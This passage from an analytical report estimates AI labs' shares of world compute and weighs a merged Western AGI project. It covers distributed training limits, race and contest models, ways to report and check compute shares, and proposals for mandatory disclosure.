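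In a note, Berg and Ho also estimate the effect of consolidation by itself. If the government built nothing extra and only combined existing resources, the largest project would have 4 to 5 times as much compute. They don't show the calculation. The base table gives a smaller figure, because the five labs together used 6.13 million H100e and OpenAI used 1.74 million:

6.13 ÷ 1.74 ≈ 3.5

If DeepMind were at the top of its range, it would be the largest lab and the multiple would be 2.8. The multiple depends even more on what the project takes over. The last column of the next table converts the multiple into time, assuming the largest project would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

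| What the project combines | Multiple of the largest lab | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain and its rivals' data centres (AI 2027, August 2027) | 2.5 | 8 months |
| Compute used by the five labs, December 2025 | 3.5 | 11 months |
| American AI compute, as estimated by Berg and Ho | 4–5 | 12–14 months |
| All operating compute owned by American companies, end of 2025 | about 7 | 17 months |

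The highest figure includes chips that run advertising systems and serve ordinary cloud customers, so a government would have to disrupt much more of the economy to reach it. The gain in every row also happens only once, because after the merger the project's compute grows no faster than the supply of new chips allows.

These figures also leave out some possible delays to a project. Berg and Ho point out that developers test a much larger training run with a series of smaller ones, and that more chips cannot always shorten this series. They also warn that a government might start the project because of a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia would find it hardest to deliver chips.

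### Whether one project could use all the chips

Adding up fleets assumes that a chip is as useful to the combined project as it was to its previous user. That assumption is reasonable for some work but poor for a single large training run.

The labs use different chips. OpenAI and SpaceXAI rely mainly on Nvidia, DeepMind mainly on Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power. Programs tuned for one type of chip need substantial changes to run well on another. If Meta's lab also used mostly Nvidia chips, the three Nvidia fleets would total about 3.4 million H100e, or 1.9 times OpenAI's. A project that wanted uniform hardware for its largest run would therefore have about half the compute implied by the 3.5 figure. It could still use the TPUs and Trainium chips for other work.

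Distance is a harder problem. In the usual method, developers put copies of a model on many groups of chips and give each group different data. After every step, the groups exchange gradients (the corrections calculated for each parameter) and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, says this method assumes very fast links, identical chips and a stable set of machines under one operator. Data centres belonging to five rival companies would lack at least the first two.

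Slow links between sites can leave chips idle. In a hypothetical training run, the gradients of a model with a trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, and a link of 400 gigabits a second takes 40 seconds to send them to another site. If each training step takes 10 seconds of computation and the sites exchange gradients after every step, the chips wait for 80 per cent of the time.

One way to reduce the waiting is to exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine the results, as *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes for pretraining across several GPU clusters. If the sites in the example exchanged 2 terabytes after every 100 steps, they would wait for only 4 per cent of the time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and the final model may be worse than one trained at a single site.

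Researchers have tried this between public supercomputers. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports training one model on LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands, which don't share a file system or a network. Each site received different parts of the dataset, and sites could join late or leave on a schedule. The experiment is good evidence that the method works, but the model was too small to show much about the method's cost at the frontier. It had 0.6 billion parameters, less than 1/4,000 of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

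*GeoPipe* (2025) instead improves how sites pass work to each other over an optical network. Its test used 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres. The paper says that slow links between sites can severely reduce training speed, and that dedicated high-capacity networks are impractical as a general solution.

A large company that controls its own network can train a model across several data centres. Google said in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest of them this way, on TPUs. It had one type of chip and its own fast links between sites. A project made from rival fleets would have to build such links. Even within one company, pooling can be difficult. AI 2027 estimated that OpenAI was renting 460,000 H100e from at least three suppliers at the end of 2024, but had only about 100,000 in a single cluster. It called a training run much larger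 than that cluster unlikely, but forecast that later runs would cover two or three data centres.

These limits matter less if training runs take up a smaller part of a lab's compute. AI 2027's best guess is that the leading company used about 20 per cent of its compute for pretraining in 2025 and will use about 1 per cent at the end of 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 5 to 35 per cent. Separate sites can run separate experiments, generate training data and answer customers' requests without exchanging gradients at every step. If the forecast is right, a project could use dispersed chips for most of its work, and the distance between sites would be a problem mainly for a few very large runs.

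Serving existing customers also reduces the compute available for research. OpenAI used about half of its compute, roughly 0.9 million H100e, for research and training. If every lab kept half of its chips for customers, the combined research fleet would be about 3.1 million H100e, again about 3.5 times OpenAI's. If the project cut off all customers, it would have 6.1 million for research, nearly 7 times OpenAI's research compute, but it would lose the revenue that pays for new chips. A forecast should therefore state whether the project keeps its predecessors' customers.

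Worse management could also reduce the gain. A single organisation may run its research less well than the best of several competitors, because it has no rival to learn from or fear. If progress rose in proportion to compute, the project would fall behind OpenAI alone only if it got less than 29 per cent of OpenAI's results from each chip, which would take extraordinary mismanagement. But if progress rose only with the square root of compute, 3.5 times as many chips would yield 1.9 times the progress, and a 47 per cent loss of efficiency would cancel the gain.

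### The debate over one Western project

Whether pooling would be wise is a separate question from how much compute it would provide. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how pooling would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

The most direct argument for one project is that Western developers would no longer race each other. A lab with close competitors has a reason to neglect safety so it can finish first. Forethought accepts this but thinks the benefit may be modest. Governments can regulate several projects, and teams inside one project may still compete. Competition can also improve safety, because labs examine each other's systems and want customers to see them as responsible.

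The effect on competition with China is less clear. Combined compute could speed up American development and enlarge the American lead, which would let the United States slow down later, when the systems became dangerous, without falling behind. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. It might also lead China to combine its own companies, perhaps faster than the United States could, or to blockade Taiwan. If politicians justified the project as a way to beat China, they could find it harder to pause.

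The count of racers matters most here. If only the United States consolidates, the five labs' 3.5-fold gain is an advantage over every Chinese developer. If China responds by merging four equal developers, its largest project gains fourfold, and the American advantage ends up slightly smaller than it was before either merger. An analyst who counts China as one racer from the start assumes this response has already happened, and will therefore overestimate what American consolidation would achieve.

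Forethought also finds arguments on both sides about whether a single project would reduce the risk of theft. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a very large one might have more staff and buildings for an intruder to exploit. Governments could instead require several companies to maintain strong security.

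Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems widely, and closer ties to the US government. These conditions could make it easier for a small group to seize control. Supporters can reply that legislators could build in safeguards, such as having the project train and test the base models and then let many companies adapt and sell them. Forethought considers such rules weaker than competition, because a powerful project could later abandon them. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

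Forethought argues that high training costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily just one, contrary to some people's view that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, for instance, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

The risk of accidents is another argument for having fewer projects. If each of five projects had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a dangerously uncontrollable system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project. But labs use similar methods and hire from each other, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and the true difference would be smaller. The result also depends on how many development efforts are counted as separate, since five labs that all adapted the same open-weight model might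 count as fewer than five.

### The number of teams in a safety race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) turns the worry about competition and safety into a mathematical model. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then avoids disaster with probability equal to its own *s*.

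A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. It will do so if that is worth more than letting the leader win:

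*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *es* > *Δ*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of *Δ* ÷ *e*, capped at 1. The race is safer when the lead is bigger or enmity is lower.

Adding teams usually shrinks the lead. With *n* teams, the best team's average lead over the second best is *μ* ÷ (*n* + 1). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 83 per cent for five teams, 80 per cent for four and 67 per cent for two. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of real risk.

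The paper finds that extra teams always increase the danger when all capabilities are public or when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger if cutting safety matters more than skill, but can reduce it if skill matters more.

A team in this model is a group that makes its own decision about safety. Anthropic and Amazon would therefore be separate teams, even though Amazon owns many of the chips Anthropic uses. An analyst who uses a table of chip owners as the list of teams will count Oracle, which isn't developing a frontier model, and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic.

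A merger can also reduce the number of teams without increasing the lead. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that capability depends only on compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.743 million H100e, 0.16 million more than DeepMind. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI had merged, the new lab would have had 1.805 million, only 0.062 million more than OpenAI. There would have been four teams instead of five, but the leader would have chosen less safety because its lead was smaller. The paper's result about fewer teams is an average over random capabilities, so a particular merger can have the opposite effect.

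### A contest for a prize

Economists often model races as contests in which spending buys a chance of winning. In the simplest version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a racer's chance equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth *V*, one racer spends *x* and all the others together spend *y*, then:

Expected net gain = *V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*

The racer keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vy* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² = 1. With *n* equal racers, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and total spending is *nx*. Substituting these gives:

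Spending by each racer = *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

Total spending = *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

Net gain for each racer = *V* ÷ *n* − *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*² = *V* ÷ *n*²

| Equal racers | Each spends | Total spending | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 4 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |

An analyst who counts four racers as three therefore lowers predicted spending from 75 to 67 per cent of the prize, even though no chips have changed hands. For a prize of $1 trillion, the difference is $83 billion. Treating a large minority stake as a takeover could cause this error.

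If racers' shares differ because some can buy compute more cheaply, total spending in the model equals the prize multiplied by one minus the HHI (measured on a scale from 0 to 1). With the base table's shares, the five labs would together spend 78 per cent of the prize. Counting Meta's lab and SpaceXAI as one racer would reduce this to 75 per cent.

In a real merger, the racers would respond. Two of four equal racers net 12.5 per cent of the prize between them. After they merge, three racers remain and the merged company nets only 11.1 per cent. It now spends 22 per cent of the prize instead of the pair's combined 37.5 per cent, while each of the other two raises its spending from 19 to 22 per cent. Its chance of winning falls from a half to a third. With three racers at the start, merging raises the pair's net gain from 22 to 25 per cent. In general, a merger of two pays only if:

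1 ÷ (*n* − 1)² > 2 ÷ *n*²

This is true when *n* is 3 or less. So in the model, two labs in a field of five would not choose to merge just to spend less on the race. They might still merge for reasons the model leaves out, such as sharing research, or because a government forced them to.

The formula also assumes that doubling a racer's spending doubles its odds against the others. If extra spending has less effect than that, everyone spends less. Total spending might halve, for example, to 37.5 per cent of the prize with four racers and 33.3 per cent with three. Counting four racers as three would still lower the forecast by a ninth.

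Real AI companies can also share the prize, since several sell similar products at once, and the contest model leaves out safety. The model is least reliable just after a merger, because it assumes the merged company can choose its spending afresh. A lab that has already bought its chips can't recover most of the money, and would probably keep them running. If two of four equal labs merged tomorrow, the new company would still have half of the chips and so, under the contest's rule, a 50% chance of winning until the other two built more.

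## Reporting a compute share and checking someone else's

In *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters together estimated that the largest share "held by a single organisation" would be 25.4 per cent at the start of 2028. If "held" means owned, the forecast implies almost no change, because Google already owned about that share at the end of 2025. If it means used, the largest share would have to more than double in two years, from OpenAI's 11 per cent.

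### A reporting form

An analyst can prevent this confusion by publishing a few lines alongside the figure. The table shows them filled in for OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind.

| | OpenAI | Google | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much research and business can the lab do? | How large is the company's supply of chips? | How much research and business can the lab do? |
| Date | End of 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2025 |
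| Unit | H100e | H100e | H100e |
| Attribution rule | User | Owner | User |
| Mergers and stakes | No mergers; Microsoft's stake listed separately | No mergers; stake in Anthropic listed separately | No mergers |
| Leases | Includes chips it rents | Includes chips it rents out | Excludes chips Google rents out |
| Hosted inference | Excluded; could add up to 25% | Included, on Google's own chips | Includes Gemini for businesses |
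| Amount | 1.74 million operating | 4.98 million sold | 1.58 million operating |
| Total | 16 million operating | 20 million sold | 16 million operating |
| Share | 10.9% | 25% | 9.9% |
| 90 per cent range, total held fixed | 7.8–13.7% | 21–29% | 6.3–15.9% |

The date matters because labs grow quickly. At about fourfold growth a year, OpenAI's compute doubles in six months. An analyst who divided a June 2026 figure for OpenAI by the world total for December 2025 would report nearly 22 per cent.

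OpenAI's share depends on both the attribution rule and the total:

| What counts as OpenAI's | Of 16 million H100e | Of 12 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Chips it uses | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Chips it uses, plus 25% for hosted inference | 13.6% | 18.2% |

The first row reflects a deliberate policy. OpenAI's chief financial officer describes the company's approach as "partnering rather than owning" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

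The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high. The total of 12 million is based on chips taking two quarters to install, and the same delay would mean that OpenAI had fewer of the newest chips in its 1.9 GW. Epoch AI estimates that uncertainty about the delay could lower OpenAI's computing power by up to 17 per cent, to about 1.45 million H100e. That would be 12.1 per cent of 12 million.

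An analyst who adds 25 per cent to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute for hosted inference probably counts some of Anthropic's chips twice. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell Claude, and Epoch AI does not try to exclude them from its estimate. They probably made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, and recorded only 20 per cent of the revenue from them.

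For later dates, there is also less reason to credit OpenAI with Microsoft's chips, because OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since the companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026.

### Spread from definitions and spread from data

Two analysts can publish different shares because they define the share differently or because they have poor data. The table separates the two causes, in percentage points of the 16 million operating total. (Google's ownership share uses the 20 million sold.)

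| Cause of the spread | OpenAI | Google and DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: owner or user | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| Definition: hosted inference in or out | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Data: 90 per cent range for compute used | 5.8 | 9.6 |

For both companies, the choice between counting compute by owner and counting it by user affects the share most. Once an analyst has chosen to count by user, poor data affect the share more than the treatment of hosted inference does. The data problem is worse for DeepMind, whose range is almost as wide as its central estimate.

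SpaceXAI, by contrast, owned most of the chips it used at the end of 2025, so counting chips by user instead of owner changed its share by only about 0.4 percentage points. Its 90 per cent range was less than a percentage point wide. The leases to Anthropic and Google have since made the choice between the two counts much more important.

### Comparing uncertain estimates

Two estimates can be ranked even when their ranges overlap, though readers often assume otherwise. If the estimates are independent and equally uncertain, and their 90 per cent ranges just touch, there is already about a 99 per cent chance that the higher one is really higher.

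A rough calculation gives the probability for any pair. It treats each estimate's logarithm as normally distributed, so that being 20 per cent too high is about as likely as being 20 per cent too low. A 90 per cent range then covers 3.29 standard deviations:

*σ* = ln(top of range ÷ bottom of range) ÷ 3.29

For labs with central estimates *a* and *b*, the gap in standard deviations is:

*z* = ln(*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*_b² − 2*ρσ*ₐ*σ*_b)

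Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 to 1. A standard normal table converts *z* into a probability.

If the errors are independent, *z* is 0.29 for OpenAI and DeepMind, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI had more compute. That is just enough to justify saying "OpenAI probably led". For OpenAI and Anthropic, *z* is 1.39 and the probability is 92 per cent, although their ranges overlap between 1.25 and 1.72 million H100e.

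Shared errors can make a ranking even more certain. Epoch AI uses some of the same assumptions about Nvidia's servers to convert both OpenAI's and Anthropic's power into H100e, so a mistake in those assumptions would move both estimates in the same direction. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the probability that OpenAI was ahead rises from 92 to 97 per cent.

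Epoch AI gives the same warning about chip owners. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 16 million H100e, with 20 to 22 per cent going to company A and 15 to 17 per cent to company B. A then has 2.0 to 3.5 million and B has 1.5 to 2.7 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more than B whatever the total is.

The installation lag affects OpenAI and DeepMind similarly. The table uses both ends of Epoch AI's range for the lag and keeps everything else at its central value.

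| Installation lag | OpenAI (millions of H100e) | DeepMind (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| Central estimate | 1.74 | 1.58 |
| Two quarters | 1.45 | 1.26 |

An analyst who shortened the lag only for DeepMind would put it ahead of OpenAI, but using the same lag for both leaves the order unchanged. The main uncertainty in this ranking is how Google divides its chips.

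A ranking of two labs is less certain when the errors in their compute estimates tend to move in opposite directions. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which makes those chips unavailable to DeepMind. If Anthropic has more of Google's fleet than analysts think, DeepMind probably has less than they think. The chance that DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic is 79 per cent if the errors are independent and 75 per cent if their correlation is −0.5.

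If the errors in the five labs' estimates are independent, the 90 per cent range for their combined compute is about 5.1 to 7.4 million H100e, or 32 to 46 per cent of the operating total. Adding the low ends of the labs' ranges, and then the high ends, gives a wider range of 4.3 to 8.8 million, or 27 to 55 per cent. That range is wider because it allows for all five estimates being too high, or too low, at once, which is unlikely. Shared errors would widen the 90 per cent range.

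Epoch AI concludes that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's compute. Dividing the labs' 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51 per cent, but a two-quarter lag would also reduce the estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta's lab. With those reductions, the five labs have about 5.3 million, or 45 per cent.

### Common faults and their signs

A reader can find many errors in a published table without access to the underlying data.

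| Sign | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shares add up to more than 100% | The table counts rented chips for both owner and user | Does each lease add to one company and subtract from another? |
| A share jumps on the date of a merger | The series shows reassigned chips as growth | Does the jump remain if earlier years combine the two companies? |
| The source gives gigawatts and a target year | The analyst treats announced capacity as operating | How much was running on the stated date? |
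| A lab has the same share as its parent | The analyst credits the lab with the parent's whole fleet | How much does the parent rent out or use for other work? |
| OpenAI and Google appear in one ranking, with Google at about 25% | The table lists some companies as users and others as owners | Does every row use the same test? |

The first check is easy to apply to the base figures. The five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's compute and the five labs used 38 per cent. These shares add up to 109 per cent because many of the chips the labs used belong to the hyperscalers and are counted twice.

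A table can be unsound even if its shares total less than 100 per cent. Suppose one lists Google at 25 per cent, OpenAI at 11, Meta at 10, Anthropic at 7 and SpaceXAI at 4. The sum is 57 per cent, but the table counts the chips that Google and Meta own and the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It therefore counts the chips that Anthropic rents from Google twice, and OpenAI appears to have less than half of its closest rival's compute.

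Forecast shares can also exceed 100 per cent. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow their fleets 33 per cent faster than the total, reaching about 80 per cent within five years. Extending the trend for a sixth year would give them 111 per cent. Long before then, the two labs could grow only as fast as chip makers increased supply.

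Announced capacity can produce an equally implausible share. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) restates the company's January 2025 commitment to secure 10 GW of American infrastructure by 2029. At the 2025 fleet's ratio of computing power to electricity, 10 GW would support about 9.2 million H100e. Dividing that by the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 would give OpenAI 57 per cent of the world's compute, more than five times its actual share.

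A parent company's fleet can differ from its lab's, as SpaceX's does. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but that leases to Anthropic left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million or less. The Google lease that began in October removed roughly another 280,000, although SpaceX was adding chips at the same time. Epoch AI also expects to combine SpaceXAI's compute with Cursor's in future estimates. A reader who sees a sudden change in the estimates for SpaceXAI should check how much of it comes from new chips, leases and the merger.

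### Which disclosures exist

Disclosure has already narrowed some estimates. The width of SpaceXAI's 90 per cent range is 24 per cent of its central estimate, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI, 74 for Anthropic, 97 for DeepMind and 104 for Meta's lab. Epoch AI attributes its confidence about Colossus partly to specific statements by SpaceX, now a listed company. SpaceXAI was also easier to measure because most of its chips were at two sites and, in 2025, were used by one lab.

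OpenAI's power figures are the best direct disclosure by a lab that rents its compute, but Friar gives them to one decimal place and doesn't say whether they cover IT power or the whole facility. Epoch AI puts the chance of the latter at 10 per cent. Rounding matters most for the early years. Friar says compute grew 9.5 times from 2023 to 2025, but the 2023 figure of 0.2 GW could be rounded from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so the true growth could be between 7 and 13 times.

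Checking such figures with a second method can show how much to trust them. For the end of 2025, the estimates based on OpenAI's spending and on its power capacity are almost the same. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is 506,000 H100e and the power estimate is 384,000. The ranges are wide enough that these two estimates are consistent, but an analyst who changed methods between the two years would get the growth rate wrong.

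Securities filings contain audited accounts, but they mostly report money. Anthropic's filing lists the four kinds of chip the company uses, but not how many it has of each or how many gigawatts they draw, as Tom's Hardware points out. The price of compute also varies within the accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts.

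Suppose long-term capacity cost $1.50 per H100e-hour and short-term capacity cost $3. If $5 billion of the quarter's bill went to short-term capacity, the whole bill would buy about 2.2 million H100e. An analyst who applied the long-term price to the whole bill would get 3.0 million, which is a third too high.

Analysts should also record which version of a filing they used. Forlini reported $542–567 billion of future compute commitments from Anthropic's October filing, while The Tribune reported $895.4 billion from an amended version about a week later. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.

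Under the EU AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or when they know that it will. They must also document the training compute and training time, and the Commission's AI Office can request these records. Together, the two figures give a rough count of the chips a run used. For example, a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP that lasted 60 days needed an average of about 58,000 H100e running at a third of peak speed. The developer's whole fleet would be at least that large. The public doesn't normally see these records.

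The most useful new disclosure would be DeepMind's share of Google's compute. If Google confirmed the central estimate of 46 per cent, the estimated range for DeepMind's compute would narrow from 1.0–2.5 million H100e to about 1.2–2.1 million, even without a better count of Google's chips. Meta could also help by publishing its lab's share. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a year-end list of chips by type would remove most of the guesswork.

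### Proposals for more reporting

The US Commerce Department has proposed two kinds of mandatory report. In January 2024, it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. In September 2024, it proposed quarterly reports from companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations or have clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The second proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

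Neither proposal would have been enough to calculate compute shares. The first left out American customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The second set its limit per cluster, at about 50,000 H100e if the operations are 8-bit. A company with ten clusters of 40,000 H100e each would have 400,000 in total with no cluster reaching the limit.

A scheme to measure shares could require cloud companies to report every customer with more than, say, 10,000 H100e. Companies that resell capacity would have to report their own customers too, or the regulator would lose track of who is using it. But customer reports wouldn't help much with DeepMind or Meta's lab, which mainly use their parents' chips. The parent companies would need to report how they divide their chips internally.

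In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how they distribute compute among uses, because a shift could indicate that AI is taking over more of AI research. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and that independent researchers estimate the same figures from public sources.

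An industry total would make the denominator more accurate and show how much compute goes to research, but it wouldn't reveal any company's share. Governments could calculate the shares from the confidential reports, but outside analysts would still have to estimate them.

Reporting seems manageable for large customers. Cloud companies already know how much capacity they bill for, and if the world total is 16 million H100e, at most 1,600 customers can have 10,000 each. Tracing resellers and ultimate parents would take more work. Reporting what customers do with the chips would take even more and would intrude on their privacy, but calculating a compute share doesn't require it.

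A stronger objection is that a competitor could use a lab's compute figures to guess when its next model will arrive or how badly it needs more capacity. Forlini reports that Anthropic has warned investors about this risk from its own suppliers, which compete with it and can see its compute requirements. Publishing only industry totals offers partial protection when there are few companies. If a government published the combined compute of five labs, each could subtract its own and learn what the other four had together.

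OpenAI has published yearly power figures, which suggests that a delayed, company-wide total is less sensitive than details of current capacity. But companies choose when to disclose, and OpenAI used its figures to present itself as growing rapidly. Chan and colleagues make a related point about compute efficiency, which leading companies may be happy to publish while those that are behind hesitate. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to leave out unflattering figures.

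The security objection is that a register of the largest clusters, their locations and their users would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur. A regulator could reduce the danger by collecting each company's total without site addresses or network details. That would make it harder to detect two companies reporting the same chips, so the regulator might need to inspect a sample of sites and contracts without keeping the details in a central database.
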